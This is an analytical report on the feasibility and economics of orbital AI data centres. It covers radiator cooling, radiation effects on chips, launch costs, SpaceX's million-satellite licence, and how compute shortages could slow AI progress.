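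The table's figures for absorbed heat correct a small error in Forethought's calculation. A surface absorbs infrared as readily as it emits it, so white paint that reflects most sunlight still absorbs most of Earth's infrared. Forethought multiplies Earth's infrared by the paint's absorptivity for sunlight, 0.09, but should use its emissivity, as Turyshev's equation does. With this correction, Forethought's radiator gets rid of about 585 watts per square metre at 20°C instead of 633. The 8 per cent difference does not change Forethought's conclusion that a satellite can cool AI chips.

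A hotter radiator can be smaller, but the chips limit its temperature. Processors slow down at about 83 to 85°C, and heat flows from a chip to a radiator only if the radiator is cooler. Forethought puts the practical maximum coolant temperature at 40 to 60°C, so the right-hand column is close to the best that current chips allow.

### Radiator weight and what has flown

The weight of the radiators is a bigger problem than their area. The International Space Station's radiators, designed in the 1990s, reject about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Forethought estimates that lightweight carbon-fibre panels could reject 175 to 360.

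| Radiator | Heat rejected per kilogram | Mass for 175 kW | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 13 W | 13.5 tonnes | In use in orbit |
| NASA's carbon-composite panels | About 90 W, inferred by Forethought | 1.9 tonnes | Tests on the ground |
| Forethought's conservative design, at 20°C | 175 W | 1.0 tonne | Calculation |
| Forethought's lighter design, at 40°C | 360 W | 0.5 tonnes | Calculation |
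| Turyshev's range | 40–200 W | 0.9–4.4 tonnes | Calculation |

The conservative design would radiate 13 times as much heat per kilogram as the space station's radiators. Running hotter accounts for a factor of about 2.5, because the station cools its ammonia to about −40°C and radiated heat rises steeply with temperature. The remaining factor of about five has to come from lighter construction, which nobody has flown at the size a data centre needs.

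Turyshev's estimate for the radiators is more cautious. His equation counts only one radiating face, which gives 2,500 square metres per megawatt. He allows 2 to 10 kilograms per square metre for structure, pipes and protection against punctures. Forethought's designs, at 2.4 and 3.6 kilograms per square metre, are near the light end of that range. But the two sources roughly agree on the mass of the whole satellite. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, or 6 to 10 tonnes for the 175-kilowatt example. Forethought's figures for the radiators' share of the total mass imply about 35 to 44 kilograms per kilowatt. Radiators like the space station's would weigh more than Turyshev's entire satellite, so the design depends on lighter ones.

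Punctures are a particular danger for large radiators with coolant running through them, because the chance of avoiding one falls exponentially with area and time. If debris punctures a 300-square-metre radiator once every ten years on average, the radiator has a 61 per cent chance of lasting five years without a puncture. A 2,500-square-metre radiator facing the same debris has a chance of less than 2 per cent. Turyshev therefore expects designers to divide large radiators into sections that they can shut off separately, which adds valves, sensors and weight.

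Another design has no separate radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the solar array, so that the array radiates their heat. The array has more than enough area, as the 175-kilowatt example shows, and the heat would travel a shorter distance. But a 16-megawatt satellite of this kind would need custom versions of almost every component.

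### Can ordinary AI chips survive the radiation?

Radiation damages a chip gradually, as electric charge builds up in its insulating layers. A single particle can also flip a bit or disturb a calculation without leaving lasting damage.

Google tested both effects by putting one of its Trillium TPUs in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect a chip in this orbit, behind a shield equivalent to ten millimetres of aluminium, to receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The TPU's high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad. Other tests still ran properly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team tried on a single chip.

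These results leave a comfortable margin at the planned altitude of 650 kilometres, but a much smaller one higher up. At 800 kilometres, Forethought estimates a dose of 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year, enough to reach the memory's threshold in one or two years. Operators would therefore find it hard to avoid crowded orbits by moving their satellites higher.

Temporary errors are a more serious problem for training. The Trillium chip made a silent error, meaning a wrong result with no warning, about once every 17 rad. In orbit, each chip would make about one every six weeks. The Google team estimates that, at one answer per second, about one answer in three million would be wrong for this reason, which most users would never notice. But in a training run on 10,000 chips, a silent error would occur about every six minutes, and a wrong number could spread into the model's parameters. The team writes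 that the effect on training needs further study.

Forethought doesn't expect these errors to be a major obstacle, partly because error-correcting codes can repair flipped bits in memory. However, Google found that most silent errors came from the processor's logic and on-chip memory, so codes that protect the main memory would not catch them. The main memory also had an error too large to correct about once every 44 rad of radiation. That is equivalent to 3.4 such errors per chip per year, at least 34 times Forethought's estimate for a comparable Nvidia chip.

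Each of these memory errors halted the test program. At that rate, a training run on 10,000 chips would stop about every 15 minutes. On Earth, Meta's 16,384-chip cluster had a hardware failure about every three hours. Developers save their progress so that a run can resume, but a run that stopped that often would spend much of its time restarting.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends several layers of protection, including repeating critical calculations, saving progress regularly and checking whether outputs make sense. Repeating a calculation on a second chip uses twice the computing capacity, so operators would probably do it only for the most important steps.

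### When nobody can replace a broken chip

In a data centre on Earth, a technician replaces a failed chip and the equipment around it continues to be useful. In orbit, a dead chip also wastes part of the solar array, the radiator and the launch. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre loses 9 per cent of its working chips each year. The share still working after five years is

0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62

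so about 38 per cent have failed. The total is less than five times 9 per cent because each year's loss applies only to the chips that are left.

Forethought adds the same 38 per cent to the cost of everything except the chips, but the right allowance depends on what the operator needs. On average, about 80 per cent of the chips are working during the five years, so an operator could deliver the planned total of computation by launching 25 per cent more capacity. An operator who needed full capacity on the last day, and sent up no replacements, would have to launch 60 per cent more.

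The 9 per cent annual failure rate comes from Meta's cluster, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Counting all of them gives a rate of 17 per cent, so the lower figure covers only about half, presumably those in the processors and their memory. At 17 per cent a year, more than 60 per cent of the chips would fail within five years. Some of Meta's failures may have been temporary or easy to fix remotely, and chips in a satellite aren't exposed to dust or humidity. But they are exposed to radiation and must survive the vibration of a launch. Nobody has run enough AI chips in orbit to know whether the true rate is higher or lower.

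Savings on solar arrays would offset part of the loss. Forethought makes its arrays 52 per cent larger than they need to be at first, so that they can still power every chip after five years of degradation. By then the panels produce 66 per cent of their original power, but only 62 per cent of the chips still work, so an array with no allowance for degradation could power them. Forethought mentions this possibility but leaves it out of its model.

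### Debris and crowded orbits

Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, provides the best evidence about collisions. Forethought reports no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years, so the true rate is very unlikely to be above one per 9,000 satellite-years. But a Starlink satellite of the kind Google's researchers studied has about 105 square metres of solar panels, and the 175-kilowatt satellite would have roughly ten times as much exposed area, with coolant running through part of it. If risk rises in proportion to area, the upper limit becomes about one failure per 900 satellite-years, still far below the expected losses from broken chips.

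This record comes from orbits with far fewer satellites than the industry is proposing. SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data centre satellites, about 50 times the number of satellites that now exist. Many would share sun-synchronous orbits, which include dawn-dusk orbits and already contain a lot of debris. Starlink satellites already make more than 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year. Forethought states that the risk to each satellite does not grow with the size of the fleet. That is hard to reconcile with its warning that a million satellites would make Kessler syndrome, a runaway chain of collisions, more likely.

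### Running models is easier than training them

A satellite that carries enough chips to hold a whole model can answer a user's question on its own. If it fails, another can take the next question. But in frontier training, thousands of chips work on one model and must combine their results after every step, so one slow connection can delay all of them.

If two groups of chips on different satellites had to exchange updates for a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, they would need to send 16 trillion bits. The best laser links between satellites today carry about 100 gigabits per second, so the exchange would take 160 seconds, while a training step on Earth typically takes a few seconds. Via Satellite's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026) quotes Brandon Karpf of the Japanese telecoms company NTT, who compares these links with the 7.2 terabits per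 second at which Nvidia connects each chip to a training cluster, 72 times as fast. His comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because Nvidia's fastest connections run within a rack, and a satellite carrying a whole rack could keep that traffic on board.

Karpf also doubts that customers would accept the delay in getting answers from orbit. A signal takes about four milliseconds to reach a satellite 650 kilometres overhead and return. Relaying it between satellites over an extra 10,000 kilometres each way adds about 67 milliseconds. That would matter for some fast services, but it would matter little for chatbots, which often take seconds to answer, or for AI agents, which may work for hours.

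Text also needs very little capacity on the link to the ground. Turyshev measures this traffic in bits per joule of computing energy. A steady link of 10 gigabits per second to a one-megawatt satellite that is busy half the time provides 20,000 bits per joule. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP for each one, so a two-kilowatt chip working at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would produce 500 tokens a second, or one for every four joules. At 32 bits per token, that is 8 bits per joule, so the link could carry about 2,500 times as much. Video would use far more of this capacity. Clouds, satellites passing out of view and competition for ground stations reduce the average speed of laser links well below their peak.

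Despite this margin, Turyshev thinks the most credible early uses are processing data that satellites collect and adding some computing to communications satellites. He considers general computing for users on Earth the hardest case, because it must compete directly with data centres on the ground. Forethought is more optimistic about inference for users on Earth, but agrees that training will be harder.

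Developers could still use orbital inference to help train models. Satellites could generate a model's practice attempts at problems and send the results to chips on Earth, which would update the model.

### Flying close together or docking

Google hopes to make training in orbit possible by flying satellites very close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power reaching the receiver falls with the square of the distance. At 5,000 kilometres, a receiver gets at best 1.6 millionths of a watt. The fast optical equipment that Google wants to reuse from data centres on Earth needs about 150 times as much, which limits the distance to roughly 300 kilometres. At a distance of about a kilometre, several beams can share the same telescope area, and each adds capacity.

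Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an example formation of 81 satellites within a one-kilometre radius, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. The formation changes shape twice during each orbit, but gravity mostly holds it together. The team calculates that small adjustments to the orbits would leave only modest drift for thrusters to correct. A satellite that broke apart could still threaten its neighbours.

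The team needs links of about 10 terabits per second, which would complete the 16-trillion-bit exchange in 1.6 seconds. In the laboratory it has achieved 0.8 terabits per second in each direction, at which the same exchange would take 20 seconds. If each satellite had 100 kilowatts of computing, the cluster would have 8.1 megawatts. A 90-day training run at 2025 scale needs about 130 megawatts for its computers, so about 16 clusters would have to work together, connected by slower links.

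Starcloud, an American start-up, plans to avoid laser links between chips by docking the computers together. Rockets would deliver modules of about 40 megawatts each, which would attach to a central spine with a large solar array. Chips could then communicate by cable or fibre, as they do on Earth. But each module would need about 37,000 square metres of radiators, the area of five football pitches, if they ran at 60°C with one face in the sun. It would also need about 226,000 square metres of solar panels, based on Turyshev's figures.

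Nobody has assembled anything like this in space. Google's researchers also argue that such a large structure would need more reinforcement and would find it harder to avoid collisions. A serious fault could disable far more computing capacity than the loss of one small satellite. A one-gigawatt system made of 100-kilowatt satellites would lose only 0.01 per cent of its capacity if one failed, but the operator would have to fly 10,000 of them.

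### What has flown so far

In November 2025, Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip. It ran a version of Google's Gemini model, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3. NSDPI sees the constellation as part of a wider Chinese military and intelligence strategy. These demonstrations show that a modern AI chip can run a language model in orbit. Forethought's account of them includes no error rates, chip failure rates or radiator performance, the measurements that would test its assumptions.

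Google, working with the satellite company Planet, followed with the launch of a refrigerator-sized satellite on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The satellite carries four TPUs and solar panels that produce about one kilowatt, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Google made contact with it after launch and reported that it was working as expected. The company planned to spend the following weeks measuring how radiation and extreme temperatures affect the chips, and hoped to operate the satellite for a year.

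WXXI News reports that heat limits this small satellite to running its model for 15 minutes at a time, and that the radiators are among its heaviest parts. The prototype's radiators are modest, so this does not disprove Forethought's calculations, but it is also no evidence that a satellite can be cooled continuously. A 175-kilowatt satellite would have to get rid of about 175 times as much heat without pausing.

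Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the laser links. The test could show whether a link keeps its speed while both ends are moving and heating up. Testing the formation would take many more satellites, because most satellites in the 81-satellite design have eight close neighbours to avoid.

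## When could orbital data centres be cheap and numerous enough to matter?

The prototype that Google launched in October 2026 generates about one kilowatt. SpaceX now has permission to launch up to a million satellites averaging 175 kilowatts of computing each. How much of that plan makes commercial sense depends mainly on the price of launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit, currently about $1,500.

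### What a gigawatt costs on Earth and in orbit

Forethought estimated the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years in three cases on Earth and three in orbit. Every case includes the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware. On Earth, the rest of the money goes on buildings, cooling, power and staff. In orbit, it goes on solar panels, radiators, satellite structures and launches, including extra equipment to make up for failed chips that nobody can replace.

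| Case | Main assumptions | Cost over five years | Relative to the grid case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, on the grid | Grid power, conventional cooling | $37.6 billion | 1.00 |
| Earth, off the grid, conservative | Own power supply with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | 1.13 |
| Earth, off the grid, optimistic | Solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion | 0.98 |
| Orbit, conservative | Launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | 1.28 |
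| Orbit, median | Launch at $100 per kg, servers 17% lighter | $35.0 billion | 0.93 |
| Orbit, optimistic | Launch at $50 per kg, servers 54% lighter | $30.3 billion | 0.81 |

Computing hardware makes up 68 per cent of the cost in the grid case, so moving to orbit can save only part of the remaining third. Even in Forethought's most optimistic case, a gigawatt is only 19 per cent cheaper in orbit, a much smaller saving than a new generation of chips can bring.

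Parity with the grid at about $100 per kilogram also depends on lighter satellites. The conservative design weighs roughly 44,000 tonnes per gigawatt, judging from Forethought's figures for the design's radiators. With the 38 per cent allowance for failed chips, each additional $100 per kilogram in launch costs adds about $6.1 billion per gigawatt. If launch costs fell to $100 per kilogram but the satellites stayed as heavy, a gigawatt would cost about $39 billion, and parity would require launch costs of about $75 per kilogram. At today's $1,500 per kilogram, a gigawatt would cost about $124 billion, more than three times the grid case.

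Forethought also calculates when solar power alone becomes as cheap in orbit as off the grid on Earth. A ground system of solar panels, batteries and a backup gas turbine costs $5,590 per kilowatt of constant power. A Starlink-type array in orbit costs $1,198 per kilowatt to make and weighs 17.56 kilograms, so the break-even launch cost is

($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56 kg ≈ $250 per kg.

This calculation counts the full cost of the ground equipment over its first five years, though solar panels on Earth last much longer. Forethought's full model spreads non-computing construction costs on Earth over 20 years. Doing the same here lowers the break-even to about $18 per kilogram, or $76 if borrowing costs 10 per cent a year. The $250 figure therefore applies best to a developer who needs the ground system for only a few years, perhaps while waiting for a grid connection. The $100 threshold for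 the whole data centre is a better guide to long-run competition.

### How reuse lowers the launch cost

Forethought expects only one rocket, SpaceX's Starship, to make launches cheap enough in the near term. Its booster, Super Heavy, lifts the upper stage, called Ship, for about two and a half minutes. The booster then flies back to the launch site, where mechanical arms on the tower can catch it. Ship continues into orbit and has to withstand temperatures above 1,400°C when it re-enters the atmosphere.

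The two stages cost about $90 million to build in Forethought's estimate, $60 million of it for the booster. The launch cost is then

($60 million ÷ flights per booster + $30 million ÷ flights per Ship + operating cost) ÷ payload.

| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Cost of one flight | Payload | Launch cost per kg | Launch cost per kg with a 100-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 | – |
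| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 | – |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 | $140 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 | $76 |
| 50 | 50 | $4.8 million | 150 tonnes | $32 | $48 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 | $29 |

The last column matters because SpaceX designed the current version of Starship to carry about 100 tonnes when fully reusable, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026). If each flight costs $5 million to operate, a Starship carrying 150 tonnes reaches $100 per kilogram after nine flights of each stage, but one carrying 100 tonnes needs 18. SpaceX typically reuses the boosters of its older rocket, Falcon 9, about 15 times, with a record of 33. But those boosters never return from orbital speed, so these figures are weak evidence about how often Ship could fly.

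Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* describes its second orbital flight, on 13 November, which released 26 Starlink satellites. The launch tower caught the upper stage the next day after 14 orbits, the first time SpaceX had recovered one. International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that the booster's return to the tower had already been called off after a low-fuel alarm, and SpaceX lost the booster in the Gulf of Mexico. Musk blamed slightly weak engines and said the loss would not delay frequent, fully reusable flights, in a post quoted by Hot Air's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (2026).

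SpaceX has caught three boosters of an earlier version and flown two of them again. By the start of December it had not recovered a booster of the current version, caught both stages on one flight, or flown any Ship twice. Current Starships therefore still belong in the first row of the table. The November catch showed that SpaceX can catch a Ship, but the cost of preparing one for another flight remains unknown.

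### Why BCG expects orbit to stay more expensive

BCG, a consulting firm, thinks orbital data centres could be technically feasible at scale within five to ten years but will probably not match the cost of those on the ground. In its 20-year model, orbital computing costs $660–750 million per megawatt today, compared with $230–300 million on Earth. BCG expects that in a decade orbital computing will cost about 1.5 times as much as computing on Earth.

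Much of BCG's disagreement with Forethought comes from their assumptions about launch costs. In BCG's realistic scenario, launch costs fall by 67 per cent, from $1,500 per kilogram today to about $500, which is twice the figure in Forethought's conservative case. The satellites' weight also halves. Under these assumptions, data centres in orbit cost 1.5 times as much as those on Earth if 10 per cent of satellites fail, and 1.8 times as much if 30 per cent do. With full Starship economics and larger satellites, the ratio falls to between 1.1 and 1.2, much closer to Forethought's 0.93.

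The models also treat chips differently. BCG attributes about half of the orbital cost to GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That comes to $330–375 million per megawatt, which is more than the total cost per megawatt of a data centre on Earth. BCG must be assuming more expensive chips in orbit, or many more of them, perhaps because one fault can force an operator to retire a whole satellite. Forethought assumes that only the failed chips stop working. Launches account for a fifth of BCG's orbital total, so even with free launches, an orbital data centre would cost about twice as much as one on Earth today.

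Bain & Company, another consulting firm, estimates a much smaller gap, with orbital computing about 50 per cent more expensive today. It thinks orbital computing could become the cheaper option by the mid-2030s if launch costs fall to between $50 and $100 per kilogram. Like Forethought, Bain assumes equal chip costs. It also puts Falcon 9's current launch cost at $600 per kilogram, which may be closer to SpaceX's own costs than to what customers pay.

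Forethought's launch figures cover building and flying the rocket but exclude any profit for SpaceX, which will matter to its competitors. If a Starship launch cost SpaceX $100 per kilogram and it charged outsiders $200, its own satellites could reach parity while Google's did not.

UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports other estimates of the launch price at which orbital data centres could compete. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, thinks it is $500 per kilogram, though Forethought found his company's published costs too optimistic. Google's researchers give $200. Andrew Cavalier of ABI Research thinks radiation protection, cooling and reliability could keep orbital data centres much more expensive than those on the ground even at $44.

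| Estimate | Launch cost per kg | Result | What the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | $500 | Orbit can compete | Data centres as a whole |
| BCG, realistic | About $500 | Orbit costs 1.5–1.8 times as much | Whole system over 20 years |
| Forethought, solar only | $250 | Equal | Off-grid power, written off in five years |
| Google | $200 | Roughly equal | Launch cost against electricity |
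| Forethought, whole system | About $100 | Roughly equal | Whole system over five years |
| Bain | $50–100 | Orbit can compete | Whole system |
| ABI Research | $44 | Orbit could still cost much more | Whole system |

Google's threshold depends heavily on how much a satellite weighs per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launching Forethought's conservative satellite costs $8,800 per kilowatt, or $1,760 a year over five years. On Earth, a constant kilowatt of electricity costs about $700 a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. In the prospectus for its June 2026 share offering, SpaceX assumes more than 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, or less than 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At the same launch price and over the same five years, launching that satellite would cost less than $400 per kilowatt a year.

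Some customers may pay extra for computing in orbit. BCG expects orbital data centres to take 10 to 15 per cent of the AI data centre market by 2040, mostly for work that can wait, such as generating batches of images, and for government data that must not cross foreign borders. SpaceX also has reason to build early at a loss, because it could secure customers and orbits before any competitor has a comparable rocket.

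### What SpaceX has permission to build

SpaceX applied for its constellation, called Starmind, in January 2026. On 4 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, opened the application for comment with a notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The notice quotes SpaceX's description of the system as a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power".

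The FCC granted SpaceX a conditional licence on 25 November. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists four deadlines and says SpaceX would lose the licence if it missed them.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Computing at 175 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 175 kW |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 17.5 GW |
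| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 87.5 GW |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 175 GW |

These deadlines put little pressure on SpaceX before 2033. The FCC treated commercial viability as outside its remit, so its approval is not evidence that the plan will be profitable.

The main deferred question is how SpaceX would dispose of old satellites. It wanted the option of moving those above 600 kilometres to other orbits around Earth or the sun instead of burning them up in the atmosphere, but the FCC asked for more evidence. iXBT's *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a Russian news report, says that SpaceX's documents place 998,240 satellites, almost the whole constellation, between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. According to International Business Times UK, SpaceX must file a final debris plan before launching any satellite above 600 kilometres, but iXBT says the condition covers only satellites that SpaceX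 does not intend to burn up.

Forethought estimates that satellites carrying 100 gigawatts of computing would release 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide on re-entry as the large constellations already planned. The effects on the ozone layer are uncertain. Satellites near the top of the planned range of altitudes would also receive much more radiation than they would in the 650-kilometre orbit Google studied.

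New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes satellites 70 to 75 metres across, with 110 square metres of double-sided radiators and solar arrays producing up to 250 kilowatts. To shed 175 kilowatts, radiators of that size would have to run at about 84°C, roughly the temperature at which today's processors slow down. SpaceX would need larger radiators, more heat-tolerant chips or a way to raise the heat's temperature before it reaches the radiators.

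On 1 December, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for these satellites. According to its press release, it fits 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 processors into a third of the space of the equivalent computer on Earth. It has no cables, tolerates radiation and can recover when a particle flips a bit. The release gives no power, weight, price or launch date, though *Nvidia ra mắt siêu máy tính cho trung tâm dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Hà Tĩnh, puts the weight at half a tonne. An ordinary 175-kilowatt data centre would hold about 70 such GPUs, so each satellite would probably carry one Kyber Galaxy.

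### Objections from astronomers and rivals

The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject the plan. According to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026), the society warned that the satellites would be brighter than Starlink's and visible for longer at night. Their radio emissions could disturb radio telescopes, and their waste heat would add to the infrared background, making faint objects harder for infrared telescopes to detect. The FCC accepted SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, but the society objects that the licence does not formally require this.

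Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat also filed petitions against the plan. Amazon called it a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Amazon competes with SpaceX in satellite internet, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, has his own orbital computing project. In March his rocket company, Blue Origin, applied to launch up to 51,600 satellites. But its New Glenn rocket carries only 45 tonnes, and Blue Origin has shelved work on reusing the upper stage. Forethought judges that Starship's competitors are three to five years behind.

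The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, wanted the FCC to approve Starmind in stages, each tied to a successful demonstration. That would have tested disposal, failures and collisions before there were many satellites. The FCC refused, and also declined to do an environmental assessment. РБК-Україна's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind* reports that the agency considers emissions from thousands of rocket launches outside its authority.

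Gartner analyst Bill Ray says companies are "wasting money" on an orbital data centre "bubble" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Kyber Galaxy*, 2026). The successful Ship catch slightly weakens his criticism, which dates from earlier in 2026, but no company has yet shown that orbital computing can make money. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that the business "may not achieve commercial viability".

### Musk's dates and SpaceX's record

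At Davos in January 2026, Musk said space would become the cheapest place for AI within two or three years, or by early 2029 at the latest. He has since given estimates of up to five years. UA.News reports that he expects the first Starmind launches in the third quarter of 2027, while SpaceX says in its prospectus that deployment could begin as early as 2028. He wants Starship to launch 30 times a day by 2030, or nearly 11,000 times a year. SpaceX's record for orbital launches in one year is 165, all by Falcon 9 in 2025.

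Earlier Starship schedules slipped. In November 2024, Musk was aiming for the first uncrewed flights to Mars as early as 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *SpaceX fails to repeat Starship booster catch, as Trump watches on* (2024). Two years later, Starship had just completed its second trip to Earth orbit. Universe Today's *SpaceX Catches Booster But Loses Ship in Starship Test Flight* reported in January 2025 that SpaceX intended to demonstrate full reuse of both stages that year. SpaceX first caught a Ship, the upper stage, almost 11 months after the end of 2025 and has not yet reflown one.

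Work planned to take one year has therefore already taken nearly two. If cheap orbital computing overran Musk's estimate of two to three years in the same proportion, it would arrive between 2030 and 2032. Forethought estimates three to five years from early 2026, or 2029 to 2031, if Starship's development stays on track. A first satellite could fly much sooner, since it needs neither cheap launches nor routine reuse, but on 1 December bettors on Polymarket put the chance of orbital data centres launching by the end of 2027 at 17 per cent.

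### How many launches would it take?

The number of launches needed depends on how much a gigawatt of satellites weighs, and estimates of that weight differ by a factor of nearly six. The table uses a payload of 100 tonnes per launch. Forethought reported in May 2026 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, allowed Starship 145 launches a year across its approved sites.

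| Source of the weight estimate | Tonnes per GW | Launches per GW | GW a year at 145 launches | Launches for the 17.5 GW due by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus | 10,000 | 100 | 1.5 | 1,750 |
| BCG | 20,000 | 200 | 0.7 | 3,500 |
| Bain | 23,000 | 230 | 0.6 | 4,000 |
| Forethought | 35,000–44,000 | 350–440 | 0.3–0.4 | 6,100–7,700 |
| Turyshev | 34,000–59,000 | 340–590 | 0.2–0.4 | 6,000–10,300 |

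SpaceX's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne looks ambitious. At that ratio, a 175-kilowatt satellite would weigh 1.75 tonnes. Forethought's lightest solar array for that much power weighs about 1.5 tonnes and Kyber Galaxy another half a tonne, which exceeds the total even without radiators and engines. If SpaceX is counting the satellite's peak power of 250 kilowatts, the satellite could weigh 2.5 tonnes, which might just be possible.

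The current launch limit would not allow SpaceX to meet its 2035 deadline, even at the satellite weight SpaceX gives. At 145 launches a year, it could put 116,000 tonnes into orbit in the eight years from 2028. That is enough for about 66,000 satellites at SpaceX's weight, or 19,000 at the lower of Forethought's estimates. Some of the first satellites would also have reached the end of their five-year lives by 2035. SpaceX would need larger payloads per launch or a higher limit. Forethought thinks the limit will probably not be an obstacle, because the administration is friendly to commercial space.

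Factories would have to increase production more steeply after 2035. Going from 100,000 satellites to 500,000 in three years means launching about 365 a day, not counting replacements. SpaceX launched about seven Starlink satellites a day in 2025, and those were much simpler.

The IEA's projection implies that data centres on Earth will add nearly 11 gigawatts of average power use each year until 2030. At the present launch limit, orbital data centres could add 2 to 14 per cent as much each year. If use on Earth kept growing by 14 per cent a year after 2030, it would reach about 208 gigawatts in 2035, and the Starmind capacity due by then would equal about 8 per cent of that. The 87.5 gigawatts due in 2038 would equal about 28 per cent of use on Earth that year.

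In Forethought's two scenarios, the growth of orbital data centres depends heavily on how soon Starship achieves rapid reuse. In the slow scenario, this happens in mid-2030, and 18 Starships that each need six days between flights make 1,095 launches in 2031, putting about 4 gigawatts of data centre capacity into orbit. In the fast one, rapid reuse comes in 2027, at least 48 Starships exist by early 2028, and daily flights bring that year's total above 10,000 launches. Capacity in orbit could then reach up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

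Starship began launching the newest Starlink satellites in 2026, which was an early step in the fast scenario. The rest of that scenario looks very unlikely to happen on schedule, because SpaceX would have to go from recovering its first Ship to flying dozens of Ships every day in little more than a year. The slow scenario fits the record better, though SpaceX could beat it by several years if the next few Ships need little repair.

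### Satellites compete for the same chips

In the fast scenario, SpaceX would probably run short of chips before it ran short of rockets. A hundred gigawatts in orbit would need about 41 million GPUs if each 175-kilowatt satellite carried 72. That is about 50 times the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. At Forethought's prices, the computing hardware would cost $2.6 trillion, three and a half times the total that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

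The 2035 deadline is less demanding. It requires 7.2 million GPUs over several years, which the chip industry could supply if SpaceX outbid other customers. But data centres on Earth could not use the GPUs sent into orbit, so Starmind increases the world's working compute only if those chips would otherwise have lacked power or a site.

So far, few of the richest developers' chips seem to be in that position. That could change if states started restricting construction or waits for turbines grew much longer, but the memory shortage would still limit how many satellites SpaceX could equip.

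## How long could a shortage of compute delay transformative AI?

If memory stays scarce through 2030, or several states stop new data centres, developers' compute will grow more slowly than it has in recent years. How much this would delay transformative AI depends on how much past progress came from compute, and on whether better algorithms could make up for the slower growth.

### How much of past progress came from compute?

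*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Nobody observes gains in algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate them as the part of models' improvement that growth in compute does not explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore causes an error in the efficiency estimate, and companies have published little about training compute since 2024.

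Because effective compute is the product of the two, their shares of progress add up on a logarithmic scale:

algorithms' share = log(efficiency gain) ÷ [log(efficiency gain) + log(compute growth)].

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and compute grows 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold and algorithms supply 42 per cent of the progress. The next table applies this calculation to several estimates. The time-horizon row comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), and the row on 231 language models comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The other rows come from Cunningham and colleagues.

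| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Algorithms' share, if compute grows 4.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 21% |
| Pretraining, leading models | 2.5-fold | 38% |
| Reaching the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2019 to 2026 | 2.5-fold | 38% |
| Pretraining of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.4) | 40% |
| METR's time horizon, including later training | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) | 46% |
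| The whole training process, estimated in 2026 | 10-fold | 60% |

The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. For time horizons, algorithms could account for anything from 31 to 71 per cent of the progress.

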